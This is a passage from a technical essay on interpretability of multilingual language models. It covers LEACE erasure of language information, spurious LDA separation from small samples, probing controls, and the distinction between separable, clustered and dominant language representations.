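The inner factors cancel, and with w = Σ⁻¹δ the formula becomes

x′ = x − δ(w·x)/(w·δ).

This w is the LDA axis. LDA whitens with S_w instead of Σ, but the two matrices differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ, which changes only the length of w. LEACE therefore measures the state along the LDA axis and subtracts a multiple of δ, the difference between the means. The map sends δ to δ − δ = 0, so the means coincide afterwards.

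In the two-language example, scaling w to (1, −0.9) gives w·δ = 1. LEACE then sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.9x₂, x₂), replacing the first coordinate with the best guess from the second. LEACE and orthogonally projecting out δ both erase the difference between the means, but if the two languages are equally common, the average squared change is 0.44 for LEACE and 1.25 for the projection.

With n languages, LEACE measures representations along all the LDA axes and subtracts along the corresponding patterns, which removes at most n − 1 dimensions. Repeated projection, which Gonen and colleagues used on mBERT, removes far more because each round removes a filter direction and leaves part of the mean difference behind. Belrose and colleagues needed to remove only 17 dimensions with LEACE to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, whereas twenty rounds of repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and still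 left the tags partly readable. For the 15 languages that Gonen and colleagues used, LEACE would remove at most 14 dimensions.

In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) compared how well LEACE and repeated projection remove language information. They tested two models that match images with captions, each with its own multilingual text encoder. Before removal, a classifier could tell which of 13 languages a caption was in from its vector with over 99% accuracy. LEACE reduced this to 3–5%, no better than guessing. With repeated projection, accuracy was still 37–50% after 128 directions had been removed.

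Erasing language changed these encoders' accuracy at matching images with captions by at most 1.5 points, about as much as removing random directions did. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), by contrast, reports that LEACE greatly improved search across languages in summaries of Swiss court cases. For German and Italian, the share of searches with the right document in first place rose by as much as 65 percentage points. The tasks probably explain the difference. In a search across languages, a shift between German and Italian vectors can put unrelated German documents ahead of the Italian match. If all the captions compared with an image are in one language, they share most of the shift, and removing it hardly changes their order.

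Reading along w also limits the damage that erasure does to other information. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a decoder, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A similar method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. A researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

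### What erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers only the languages and data used to fit the eraser. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) fitted LEACE to sentence vectors from 12 languages in three decoders. In plots of what remained after erasure, sentences in those languages mixed, but sentences in six other languages still partly clustered by language. The part that LEACE removed also separated those six, so some of the removed directions were shared with languages outside the fit.

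LEACE also leaves nonlinear information in place. It applies the same linear map to every language, so it generally doesn't remove differences in covariance, which LDA also misses. When two languages have equal means, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant, but a linear threshold can sometimes still separate them. For example, if nine-tenths of one language's tokens lie at 1 and the rest at −9, while nine-tenths of the other's lie at −1 and the rest at 9, both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of tokens correctly. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because the few distant points give any predictor with a nonzero slope a higher loss than a constant.

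Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to remove nonlinear information too. They train a network to compress each vector into a code that is statistically independent of the label, and to rebuild the vector from the code and the label. If both parts succeed perfectly, no classifier can recover the label from the code. Their proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the label. This is doubtful for language, since web texts in different languages cover different topics.

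After the languages' means are equalised, language can also remain readable if something else about the token is known, such as its part of speech. Suppose that along one direction, nouns lie at 1 and verbs at 0 in both languages, but 60% of language A's tokens are nouns and only 40% of B's. The means are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Any edit that equalises them and keeps nouns 1 above verbs in both languages must move A down by 0.2 relative to B, so nouns in the two languages end up 0.2 apart.

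*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for two binary labels. If the labels are associated, and one is erased from the overall means while the other stays linearly readable, then the erased label's two classes must still have different means within at least one group defined by the other label. In tests of LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes in four image encoders, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups in every encoder. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise reports that low linear readability overall doesn't guarantee low readability within classes. For multilingual encoders, the obvious test is to erase language and then train separate language probes on nouns, verbs and punctuation.

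Later layers can make the erased information linearly readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of an object's spatial extent from the average of the token vectors. After one attention step, in which tokens exchange information, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% without erasure. LEACE's guarantee covered only the average, not the individual tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues also fitted LEACE to averages and then applied it to single tokens, so their work has the same limitation.

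### Choosing the vector to report

A large LDA weight on coordinate 300 shows that the coordinate helps a linear rule tell the languages apart, given all the other coordinates. It doesn't show that the languages differ on coordinate 300, or which language has higher values there. Researchers can check this by comparing the language means on that coordinate. If the means are equal, the languages may still differ in spread there, but the LDA weight comes from the coordinate's relation to other coordinates.

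| Purpose | Vector |
|---|---|
| Identify the language of a new hidden state | The LDA axis, w |
| Show where two languages differ on average | The difference between their means, δ |
| Show which differences lie behind one of several LDA axes | Its pattern, S_w w |
| Erase linearly readable language with the least change | w for reading and δ for subtracting; with more languages, all the axes and their patterns |

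A mean shift moves hidden states along δ, while *CLaS-Bench* steers decoders along w, so results from one method may not hold for the other.

Haufe and colleagues advise against interpreting a pattern without checking how well its filter works. If the filter extracts the signal poorly, leftover noise shows up in the pattern too. For an LDA axis, one can check this by measuring how well the axis separates the languages in held-out data.

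## Separation that comes from too few samples

Held-out data are essential because LDA can separate groups that don't differ. Suppose a researcher labels each vector "Finnish" or "Swahili" by tossing a coin. If there are few vectors relative to the number of dimensions, the LDA axis will still show two distinct clusters.

### Any labels will do

If three points on a sheet of paper are not all on one line, and each is coloured red or blue, a straight line can always separate the red points from the blue ones. With four points at the corners of a square, a line can do this for 14 of the 16 possible colourings. The two exceptions are those in which one pair of opposite corners is red and the other pair is blue.

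In d dimensions, the same is true of any d + 1 points in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Give each point xᵢ a target yᵢ of 1 or −1 and solve

wᵀxᵢ + b = yᵢ.

The system has d + 1 equations and d + 1 unknowns (the entries of w and the threshold b), so it has a solution for every choice of targets. Every labelling is therefore linearly separable.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. If a dividing plane for the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so one separable labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. For p points and a plane with a free threshold, the number of separable labellings comes to

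2 · [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dividing by the total of 2ᵖ labellings gives the chance that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. This is 1 up to d + 1 points and exactly one half at 2(d + 1). With 768 dimensions, the halfway mark is 1,538 points, and the drop around it is steep. A plane can separate 99.99% of the labellings of 1,400 points, but only 0.004% of those of 1,700.

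The development set of FLORES-200 has 997 sentences per language, so two languages give 1,994 sentence vectors. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to 4,097 points under any labels, more than twice that number. A perfect score on the sentences used for fitting is therefore guaranteed, whatever the vectors encode, unless some of them coincide. Even the 3,988 vectors from four languages could be assigned to four groups at random and still be separated perfectly.

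The solution above places every point of one group at exactly 1 and every point of the other at exactly −1, which statisticians call data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes the direction that puts the two piles as far apart as possible, and notes that this direction matches the LDA axis when the sample is large enough for LDA to be well defined. With fewer samples, some directions have no within-group variance, so the denominator of Fisher's ratio is zero along them.

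scikit-learn's default solver avoids the division by discarding those directions, but this doesn't remove the false separation. For 1,994 Gaussian vectors with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions and coin-toss labels, it would still place the two groups about 1.9 standard deviations apart.

*Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies samples of fixed size as the number of dimensions grows, and describes directions along which independent test data pile up as well as the training data. Such a direction can classify new data almost perfectly, so separation found with a small sample can still be genuine.

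### From a perfect fit to a negligible one

With 2,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, a plane almost never separates random labels perfectly, but LDA still produces two visible groups. For two classes, the LDA axis is the direction found by an ordinary least-squares regression of the labels on the coordinates, and R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the regression reproduces.

After subtracting their average, the N labels form an arrow in a space of N − 1 dimensions. The regression projects this arrow onto the d dimensions that the coordinates span. If the labels are random, the arrow has no preferred direction, and on average a share d/(N − 1) of its squared length lies in that space. Here this is 768/1,999, or 0.38. For two groups of equal size, the distance between their means along the axis, in within-group standard deviations, is

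D = 2√(R²/(1 − R²)),

which gives 1.6.

| Vectors, with 768 dimensions | Expected R² | Apparent separation | Accuracy on the same vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 58% |
| 352,000 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 52% |

The accuracies hold if the scores are roughly Gaussian. On new vectors, the accuracy would be 50% in every row. In the first row, a plane that perfectly separates the 1,000 vectors nearly always exists, but LDA misplaces about 3% of them because it minimises spread rather than errors.

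The last row uses the same sample size as Chang and colleagues used for XLM-R, 4,000 tokens from each of 88 languages. With more than two groups, d/(N − 1) is the average over the axes, and the first axes exceed it because LDA ranks them by how well they separate the groups. When the average is only 0.002, this excess hardly matters, provided that the tokens are independent.

### Groups that weren't there

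In 2019, biologists who study the shapes of bones and skulls found a similar problem in one of their standard plots, which uses between-group principal component analysis (PCA on the group means). This method is the same calculation as DensRay with balanced weights. Biologists had adopted it for studies with more measurements than specimens, where LDA is undefined.

Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, drew three groups of 40 from a single distribution and plotted them with 12, 120 and 360 variables. The groups moved further apart as the number of variables grew. With m specimens per group and d independent variables of variance 1, the squared distance between two group means is 2d/m on average, even if the true means are equal. This distance adds up over all d variables and the plot preserves all of it, while the specimens' spread along any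 one axis stays near 1.

In *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, Bookstein (2019) simulated 30 specimens in three arbitrary groups, with 300 variables of pure noise. In each of a dozen repetitions, the groups separated completely and their means formed a nearly equilateral triangle. The expected length of its sides is √60, or about 7.7 standard deviations.

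Bookstein also found that a small group tends to end up at the extreme of an axis, because its mean is the least accurate. The same could happen to a language with far fewer sentences than the others, which would make it look like the most distinctive language on a plot.

The biologists disagreed about the remedy. Bookstein called between-group PCA "always untrustworthy, never authoritative", while Cardini and colleagues recommended caution and significance tests in the full space. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, tried leaving out one specimen at a time, computing the axes from the rest and plotting the omitted specimen on them. This removed most of the false separation. But tests on the cross-validated scores were still significant in about 15% to 25% of simulations with no true group difference, instead of the expected 5%. The positions of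 the group means also remained distorted.

Cardini and colleagues found less false separation when the variables were correlated, because correlated measurements vary in fewer independent directions. This should help DensRay, since an encoder's coordinates are correlated too. It doesn't help LDA, because whitening removes the correlations. Suppose 2,000 vectors vary equally in 20 directions and very little in the other 748. With random labels, the groups would be about 0.2 standard deviations apart along DensRay's direction, but 1.6 along LDA's.

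Even when every direction has the same true variance, whitening a sample of this size increases the false separation from 1.2 to 1.6, because the estimated variances differ by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur theorem, which Bookstein uses to explain the false groups, gives the approximate range of these estimates. If every true variance is 1 and y is the ratio of dimensions to samples, the variances along the sample's principal components run from (1 − √y)² to (1 + √y)², which here is 0.14 to 2.6. LDA divides by these variances, so it magnifies differences along directions where the sample variance is small only by chance.

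Shrinkage counteracts this by blending the estimated covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction. In the example with 20 wide directions, an α of 0.1 would bring LDA's false separation down to about 0.2 as well. But it would also weaken any real difference between languages along the narrow directions, so researchers should choose the amount of shrinkage by its effect on held-out data. More shrinkage is not always better, and *Optimal Test-Data Piling* describes cases in which the best axis for new data comes from subtracting a constant from the variances instead of adding one.

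### Counting passages instead of tokens

Two tokens from the same passage are not independent samples of a language, because they share a topic and an author, and the passage often repeats names and words. Neighbouring hidden states are also computed from the same context.

If a sample has k tokens from each passage, and two tokens from one passage have a correlation of ρ along some direction, then m tokens determine the mean along that direction only as precisely as

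m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. XLM-R's Sundanese text filled 137 sequences. If the 4,000 Sundanese tokens came evenly from these, there were about 29 per sequence. They would be worth about 1,050 independent tokens at ρ = 0.1 and 265 at ρ = 0.5. The correlation is probably highest along directions that encode topic or style, and these are also the directions in which random groups of passages differ most.

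The risk of chance separation is small for the plots of XLM-R as a whole. Even in the worst case, where all tokens in a sequence are identical, the sample would contain about 44,000 sequences. Random labels would then give an R² of about 0.017, or a separation of 0.27 standard deviations between two groups. But the position of a single small language could be badly wrong. In the same worst case, chance would move the Sundanese mean about 2.4 standard deviations from its true position in the whitened space, compared with 0.4 if all 4,000 tokens were independent.

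Dependence between tokens from the same document also undermines held-out tests that split the data by token. Suppose we randomly split 400 documents in one language into two equal groups. With 768 dimensions, a plane can separate the two groups' document means however the groups are chosen. If tokens stay close to their document's mean along the resulting axis, new tokens from the same documents will also fall on the correct side, and the random groups will look separable in the held-out test. Testing on tokens from new documents would reveal the error. The control that splits one language into random groups should therefore divide documents rather than tokens.

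Splitting by document still leaves both parts in the same corpus. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their texts. On the corpora used for training, the probes' agreement with the true levels averaged 0.141 above a baseline, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On other corpora, the advantage shrank to 0.043.

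### Random labels for words

Language researchers also test probes with meaningless labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model older than BERT. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same probes to predict those tags. They call the random-tag task a control task, and they define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

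| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

These accuracies were measured on sentences not used for training. The probes could do well because the same words recur with the same random tags, so a probe that can identify a word can also predict its tag. Control tasks therefore measure how far a probe can succeed by identifying words, which is a different problem from overfitting to a small sample. If each token received its own random label instead, no probe could beat chance on new text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) obscures this difference when it describes a control task simply as assigning random labels to inputs.

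Token recognition matters for language axes because a single token often reveals its language. A researcher could divide XLM-R's vocabulary at random into two sets and fit an LDA axis to separate them. If that axis worked nearly as well on new documents as the axis for Finnish and Swahili, token recognition would be enough to explain why the two languages separate.

Later researchers questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, and argues that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Control tasks are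 still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

*Information-Theoretic Probing* proposes measuring how much information a vector adds to the word alone. In English, a word's fixed vector left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech and its mBERT vector left 0.23, a gain of only 0.16 bits out of the original 3.61. In Basque the estimated gain was slightly negative, which is impossible in theory, so the probes must have been imperfect. A researcher could apply the same comparison to language identification by first predicting the language from the token ID, then measuring how much the hidden state improves the prediction.

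Another way to do this is to adapt a control by Mehrafarin and Konstas. They suspected that their probes might just detect a hidden state's position in the reasoning, so they shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For language, one could shuffle the labels among all occurrences of the same token. Tokens found in only one language would keep their label, so the control would preserve everything that vocabulary can explain. If the real labels still gave better results on new documents, the advantage would have to come from context.

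### A test for an LDA plot

Shuffling labels also shows how well a complete analysis performs when there is nothing to find. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples for a probe with 8,192 inputs, so the probe could fit any labels perfectly. It therefore scored the probe on examples left out of training, then shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times at each layer. With the real labels, accuracy peaked at 87%, and from layer 16 onward it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

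Each repetition with shuffled labels must include every choice made with the real labels, such as picking the best layer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, where 0.5 is chance, but the best layer for one model reached 0.622. With the real labels, the best layers scored between 0.71 and 0.77. A researcher who reports the best layer for the real labels should compare it with the best layer for the shuffled ones.

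For LDA on an encoder, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Divide the documents at random into two parts, keeping all passages and translations of a document together.
2. Using only the first part, choose the layer and the amount of shrinkage, and fit the axes.
3. Project the second part onto these axes. Plot those points, and measure how far apart the languages lie and how often the nearest mean belongs to the right language.
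4. Reassign the language labels at random among whole documents in both parts and repeat the previous two steps, about 200 times. With translations, shuffle the labels among the versions of each document.
5. Report the separation in both parts, for the real and the shuffled labels.

The gap between the fitting data and the held-out data shows how much the plot of the fitting data overstates the separation. Suppose two languages have Gaussian clouds whose means lie 5 standard deviations apart along the ideal axis. With 1,000 independent vectors from each language and 768 dimensions, LDA would show the means about 6.6 standard deviations apart in the fitting data and 3.8 apart in new data. The held-out separation is below 5 because the estimated axis differs from the ideal one, and a larger sample could increase it.

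A weak held-out result from a small sample doesn't show that the information is missing. *Before the Choice* (2026) found that a control probe on 5,376-dimensional states improved from 0.394 to 0.752 as its training set grew from about 218 to 852 examples. With still more data, it scored 0.886 on new families of examples.

A good held-out result doesn't show that training produced the separation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance in cross-validation, using each sentence's average token vector from a BERT with random weights. An untrained XLM-R would probably separate Finnish from Swahili too, because different tokens have different starting vectors even when those vectors are random. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the encoder would show how much of the separation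 was there before training.

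## Separable, clustered and dominant are different properties

If an LDA plot passes all these checks and sentences from new documents still form one cloud per language, the plot is evidence that the encoder's hidden states are separable by language, meaning that a linear rule can tell the languages apart. It is not evidence that the languages are clustered or that language is dominant. Languages are clustered if a hidden state's nearest neighbours mostly come from text in the same language. Language is dominant if it accounts for much of the variance in the hidden states.

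Dominance has a simple measure. With equal samples from n languages, the share of the variance that lies between languages is

η² = (tr S_b / n) / (tr S_b / n + tr S_w),

where tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. LDA already computes both matrices, so this number costs nothing extra.

### One coordinate in 101

A hypothetical encoder produces hidden states with 101 coordinates. The first hundred encode content and vary independently, each with a variance of 1 and the same distribution in Finnish and Swahili. The last coordinate averages 0 in Finnish and 1 in Swahili, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. If all the distributions are Gaussian, a threshold of 0.5 on the last coordinate misclassifies about one token in 3.5 million.

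The content coordinates, however, determine which tokens lie close together. The average squared distance is about 200 between two tokens of the same language and 201 between tokens of different languages. In a sample of 1,000 tokens per language, a token's nearest neighbour is from the same language about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

| | Original space | After whitening | LDA axis alone |
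|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the best linear rule | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Nearest neighbour in the same language | 55% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Language's share of the variance | 0.25% | 20% | 96% |

Whitening leaves separability unchanged, because a linear classifier can adjust its weights to undo any invertible linear map. It does change distances and variances, stretching the language coordinate tenfold. The LDA projection then discards the hundred coordinates in which the languages mix. A reader who sees only the projection would think that the languages form clusters and that language is dominant, but neither is true in the original space.

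Clustering doesn't guarantee separability either. If Finnish tokens formed two tight clumps at opposite corners of a square and Swahili tokens formed two at the other corners, every token's neighbours would share its language. But no straight line could classify more than three of the four clumps correctly, and LDA would find no axis because the two languages' means would coincide. Language can also be dominant without all languages being separable. If Finnish and Estonian overlapped completely and Swahili lay far away, language would account for most of the variance, but Finnish and Estonian would be indistinguishable.

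### Two classifiers on LaBSE

A real encoder shows a gap almost as wide as the one in the invented example. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested how well two classifiers could identify the language of FLORES-200 sentences in 204 languages. One was a linear probe. The other stored 200 reference sentences per language, 40,800 in all, found the 256 nearest to each test sentence, and chose the most common language among them.

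| Model and layer | Vector | Linear probe (F1) | Nearest neighbours (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, first | Average of tokens | 95.13 | 88.35 |
| LaBSE, middle | Average of tokens | 94.18 | 78.85 |
| LaBSE, last | Average of tokens | 70.89 | 3.92 |
| LaBSE, last | Marker token | 30.03 | 7.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, first | Average of tokens | 94.21 | 83.69 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, middle | Average of tokens | 91.76 | 55.32 |
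| Qwen2.5-0.5B, last | Average of tokens | 92.46 | 71.73 |

The paper attributes the collapse in LaBSE's last layer to the deeper layers erasing the language signals the neighbour classifier needs. But the probe's score of 70.89 shows that much of the language information is still there, although it no longer determines which sentences are close together.

With 256 neighbours and only 200 references per language, at least 56 votes always go to other languages. A language whose sentences form a separate cluster would still win with 200 votes, and the first layer's score of 88.35 shows that the method can work. But with so many neighbours, the test measures clustering over large regions, and a vote among the five nearest sentences might reveal some local clustering that it misses. If the 200 references are the same sentences in every language, a perfectly aligned encoder would return all 204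 versions of the closest sentence and 52 versions of the next. Each language would then get one or two votes, and the winner would be close to random.

The probe may also have had more data, since the training split has 997 sentences per language and the neighbour classifier used 200 of them. That could explain some of the gap in the last layer, but the neighbour classifier was only seven points behind in the first layer with the same difference in data.

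Of LaBSE's final vectors, the average of the tokens scores higher for language identification with the linear probe, but the marker token scores higher with the nearest-neighbour classifier. LaBSE's training on translations acted on the marker token, which probably explains why its language is so much harder to identify linearly.

### Distances need a baseline

Between LaBSE's middle and last layers, the neighbour score on FLORES-200 fell from 78.85 to 3.92. The mean cosine similarity between translations, measured over seven collections, only fell from 0.758 to 0.754. The change does not show in the mean similarity because whether a translation is a near neighbour also depends on how close everything else is.

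The same problem affects the comparison of two encoders in *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?* (Bohra and Bohra, 2026). The paper uses LaBSE and multilingual E5, an encoder trained for search, to encode 20,000 English product listings and their machine translations into Spanish and Japanese. The last two distance rows below give the distance between translations divided by the distance between random pairs.

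| | Multilingual E5 | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for language (chance 33.3%) | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| Cosine distance, English to Spanish | 0.081 | 0.145 |
| Cosine distance, English to Japanese | 0.113 | 0.165 |
| Cosine distance, random pair | 0.246 | 0.679 |
| English to Spanish, relative to random pair | 33% | 21% |
| English to Japanese, relative to random pair | 46% | 24% |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours, English and Spanish | 0.41 | 0.43 |
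| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours, English and Japanese | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Bohra and Bohra point out that language is harder to read from LaBSE than from E5, although LaBSE's translations are no closer together, and infer that the two measures capture different properties. They are right, but the raw distances are poor evidence because E5's vectors all lie in a narrower cone. LaBSE's translations are closer than E5's relative to random pairs, but further apart relative to a light rewording of the English text. The Spanish translation is 13.7 times as far from the English as the rewording is in LaBSE, and 7.4 times as far in E5. Neighbour overlap is better evidence because it depends only on the order of the distances. For Spanish, it hardly differs between the encoders, although the probes differ by 15 points.

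A probe accuracy of 99.9% also does not reveal the large differences among languages within E5. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the same encoder to search a pool of 4,880 passages, 488 in each of ten languages. For each Chinese query, they took the top 20 results and removed every version of the correct passage. Of the wrong answers that remained, an average of 17.0 per query were in Chinese and 0.4 were in the other nine languages combined. If language had no influence, about one in ten would have been in Chinese.

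Retrieval across languages worked much better for English queries. Their top 20 results contained, on average, 72% of the ten versions of the correct passage, compared with 26% for Chinese queries and 18% for Russian ones. So clustering can be strong for one language and weak for another in the same encoder, and an average over languages can hide this.

The size of the search pool also matters. Lin and colleagues compared decoders' vectors for sentences in 18 languages and found that an unrelated sentence in the same language was closer than the translation in 36.2% of comparisons. Each comparison involved only one unrelated sentence. In a search through thousands, at least one would be closer than the translation far more often.

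### Language in the small directions

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested dominance more directly, in 21 decoders. They split each layer's hidden states into the leading principal components, enough to cover 98% of the variance, and the remaining directions. They trained linear probes for ten languages on each part and on the full hidden states.

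In the middle layers of most BLOOM models and all the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, two components were enough to explain 98% of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, the other 4,094 directions account for the remaining 2%. Language probes on the two leading components did no better than the 10% expected by chance, whereas probes on the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate. Language can therefore account for little more than 2% of the variance in these layers, although it is almost perfectly separable.

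The neighbourhoods in Qwen3-8B also mixed languages. Holmström and colleagues found each token's five nearest neighbours among 100,000 tokens and scored the mixing from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours and the share of other languages that appear in any neighbourhood. It peaked at 0.63. If every language appeared in some neighbourhood, that score means nearly half the tokens had neighbours in three or more other languages. The model's languages are thus separable, only loosely clustered, and far from dominant.

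The other two families, OPT and XGLM, showed no such reversal. The probe on the leading components did about as well as the probe on the whole hidden state, and the remaining directions held little information about language. This is weak evidence that language is dominant in those models, because it took hundreds or thousands of components to cover 98% of the variance. In XGLM-4.5B it took 1,702 of 2,048, so the probe on the leading components used nearly the whole hidden state.

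Punglia and colleagues found that deleting ten high-variance directions from Qwen3-8B badly damaged an existing language probe. This seems to contradict the Qwen3 result, but both could hold if language lies in the third to tenth components and not in the first two. They also used only the last token of each prompt, whose hidden states may vary differently from those of tokens throughout a sentence.

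Holmström and colleagues did not test encoders. Language does dominate in the word vectors examined in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025). Each word has a fixed vector, and the first two principal components mainly separated English from Japanese. Removing these two components largely eliminated the language clusters. The same study found language clusters in the lower layers of mGTE, a multilingual text encoder, but more mixing in the higher ones.

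*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) reports η² across 15 languages for XLM-R, but for summary statistics of each example's vectors rather than the vectors themselves. Angular dispersion, which measures how widely the vectors spread in direction, depended most on language. These values don't show whether language is dominant in XLM-R, because a summary statistic can differ greatly between languages even when the hidden states vary mostly with content.

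### Why XLM-R's languages overlap in some plots

*Topology Matters*, a 2025 workshop paper, plotted XLM-R's representations of six languages with PCA and with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together in the plot. The languages overlapped, which the paper describes as obscuring language identity. Yet Chang and colleagues' LDA plots of XLM-R separate languages loosely by family, and Libovický and colleagues' classifier identified 73 languages from the same model's representations with 95% accuracy.

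PCA and LDA can both be right because they choose different directions. PCA picks the directions with the most variance, whatever causes it. In the example with 101 coordinates, PCA would rank the language coordinate last because its variance is only 0.26, while LDA would rank it first. A plot of the first two principal components would show Finnish and Swahili thoroughly mixed.

If a line separates two groups of points in a two-dimensional linear projection, a hyperplane also separates them in the full space, but groups that overlap in the projection may still be far apart along any of the other 766 dimensions. The PCA plots therefore suggest that language is not the main source of variance along XLM-R's first two principal components, but they can't show that XLM-R's representations don't encode language.

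A t-SNE plot is a nonlinear projection, and overlap between languages in the plot suggests that neighbourhoods contain several languages. The distances between clusters mean little. *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021), which includes t-SNE plots of both mBERT and XLM-R, warns that the shapes and locations of the regions carry no useful information.

| Plot | What separation suggests | What overlap suggests |
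|---|---|---|
| LDA, on held-out data | The languages are separable | Their means are close along the axes shown |
| PCA | The languages are separable, and language contributes to the largest variation | Other things cause most of the variation along the axes shown |
| t-SNE | The languages are clustered | Neighbourhoods contain several languages |

The choice of layer can affect whether languages appear clustered as much as the choice of plot does. *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?* (2020) used t-SNE to plot sentence vectors from every layer of four encoders. In the last layers of mBERT and XLM-R, the sentences returned to separate regions for each language, while in LASER and XLM they ended up in a shared space. Languages can therefore overlap in XLM-R's middle layers and still form clusters in its last one.

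Numerical measures of similarity can mislead in the same way as plots. *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* uses a measure called CKA and finds that layer seven of XLM-R is the most cross-lingual. Like SVCCA, CKA ignores the languages' means, so this result doesn't conflict with the LDA plots, in which Chang and colleagues could still distinguish the languages at layer seven.

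### Which language is a hidden state in?

Researchers studying decoders often ask which language a model uses internally, as if each hidden state had to belong to one. Bayazit and colleagues compared a geometric method and a decoding method for identifying that language, and the two often give different answers. The geometric method fits a Gaussian to each language's hidden states, while the decoding method generates a short continuation from the state and identifies its language.

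The decoding method favoured English even on exam questions in ten other languages, most clearly between halfway and three-quarters of the way through models such as Llama-3.1. Part of this bias came from the decoding step itself. When Bayazit and colleagues applied a learned correction before decoding, to map each layer's states to the form the output layer expects, the probability shifted towards the language of the question. But the correction may replace what the intermediate layer encodes with what the model will eventually produce.

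The two methods also seldom chose the same language throughout training, as measured in checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B. Changing the subject of the questions made little difference.

The Gaussian method is closest to a test of separability, though it allows curved boundaries, as quadratic discriminant analysis does. It doesn't test clustering. In the example with 101 coordinates, it would assign nearly every token to the correct language with high confidence, although 45% of nearest neighbours are in the other language. The decoding method tests none of the three properties. It shows which words the output layer scores highest, and that layer uses a separate direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a hidden state deep inside the German cloud can still score highest on an English word.

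A PCA step can also distort the geometric method's results. Holmström and colleagues criticise a version that keeps only the components covering 98% of the variance before fitting the Gaussians. In layers where two components reach that threshold and hold no language information, the Gaussians overlap and the languages appear to have merged. Yet the language can still be identified from the full hidden states in those layers with at least 96% accuracy. Reports of early mixing from methods of this kind therefore need to be checked with a probe on the discarded directions.

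### Three measurements on speech

Speech researchers have done the most to measure these properties separately. In *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026) trained HuBERT, an encoder that learns from unlabelled recordings, on 500 hours each of English and French. They measured what they call separability, discrimination and segregation.

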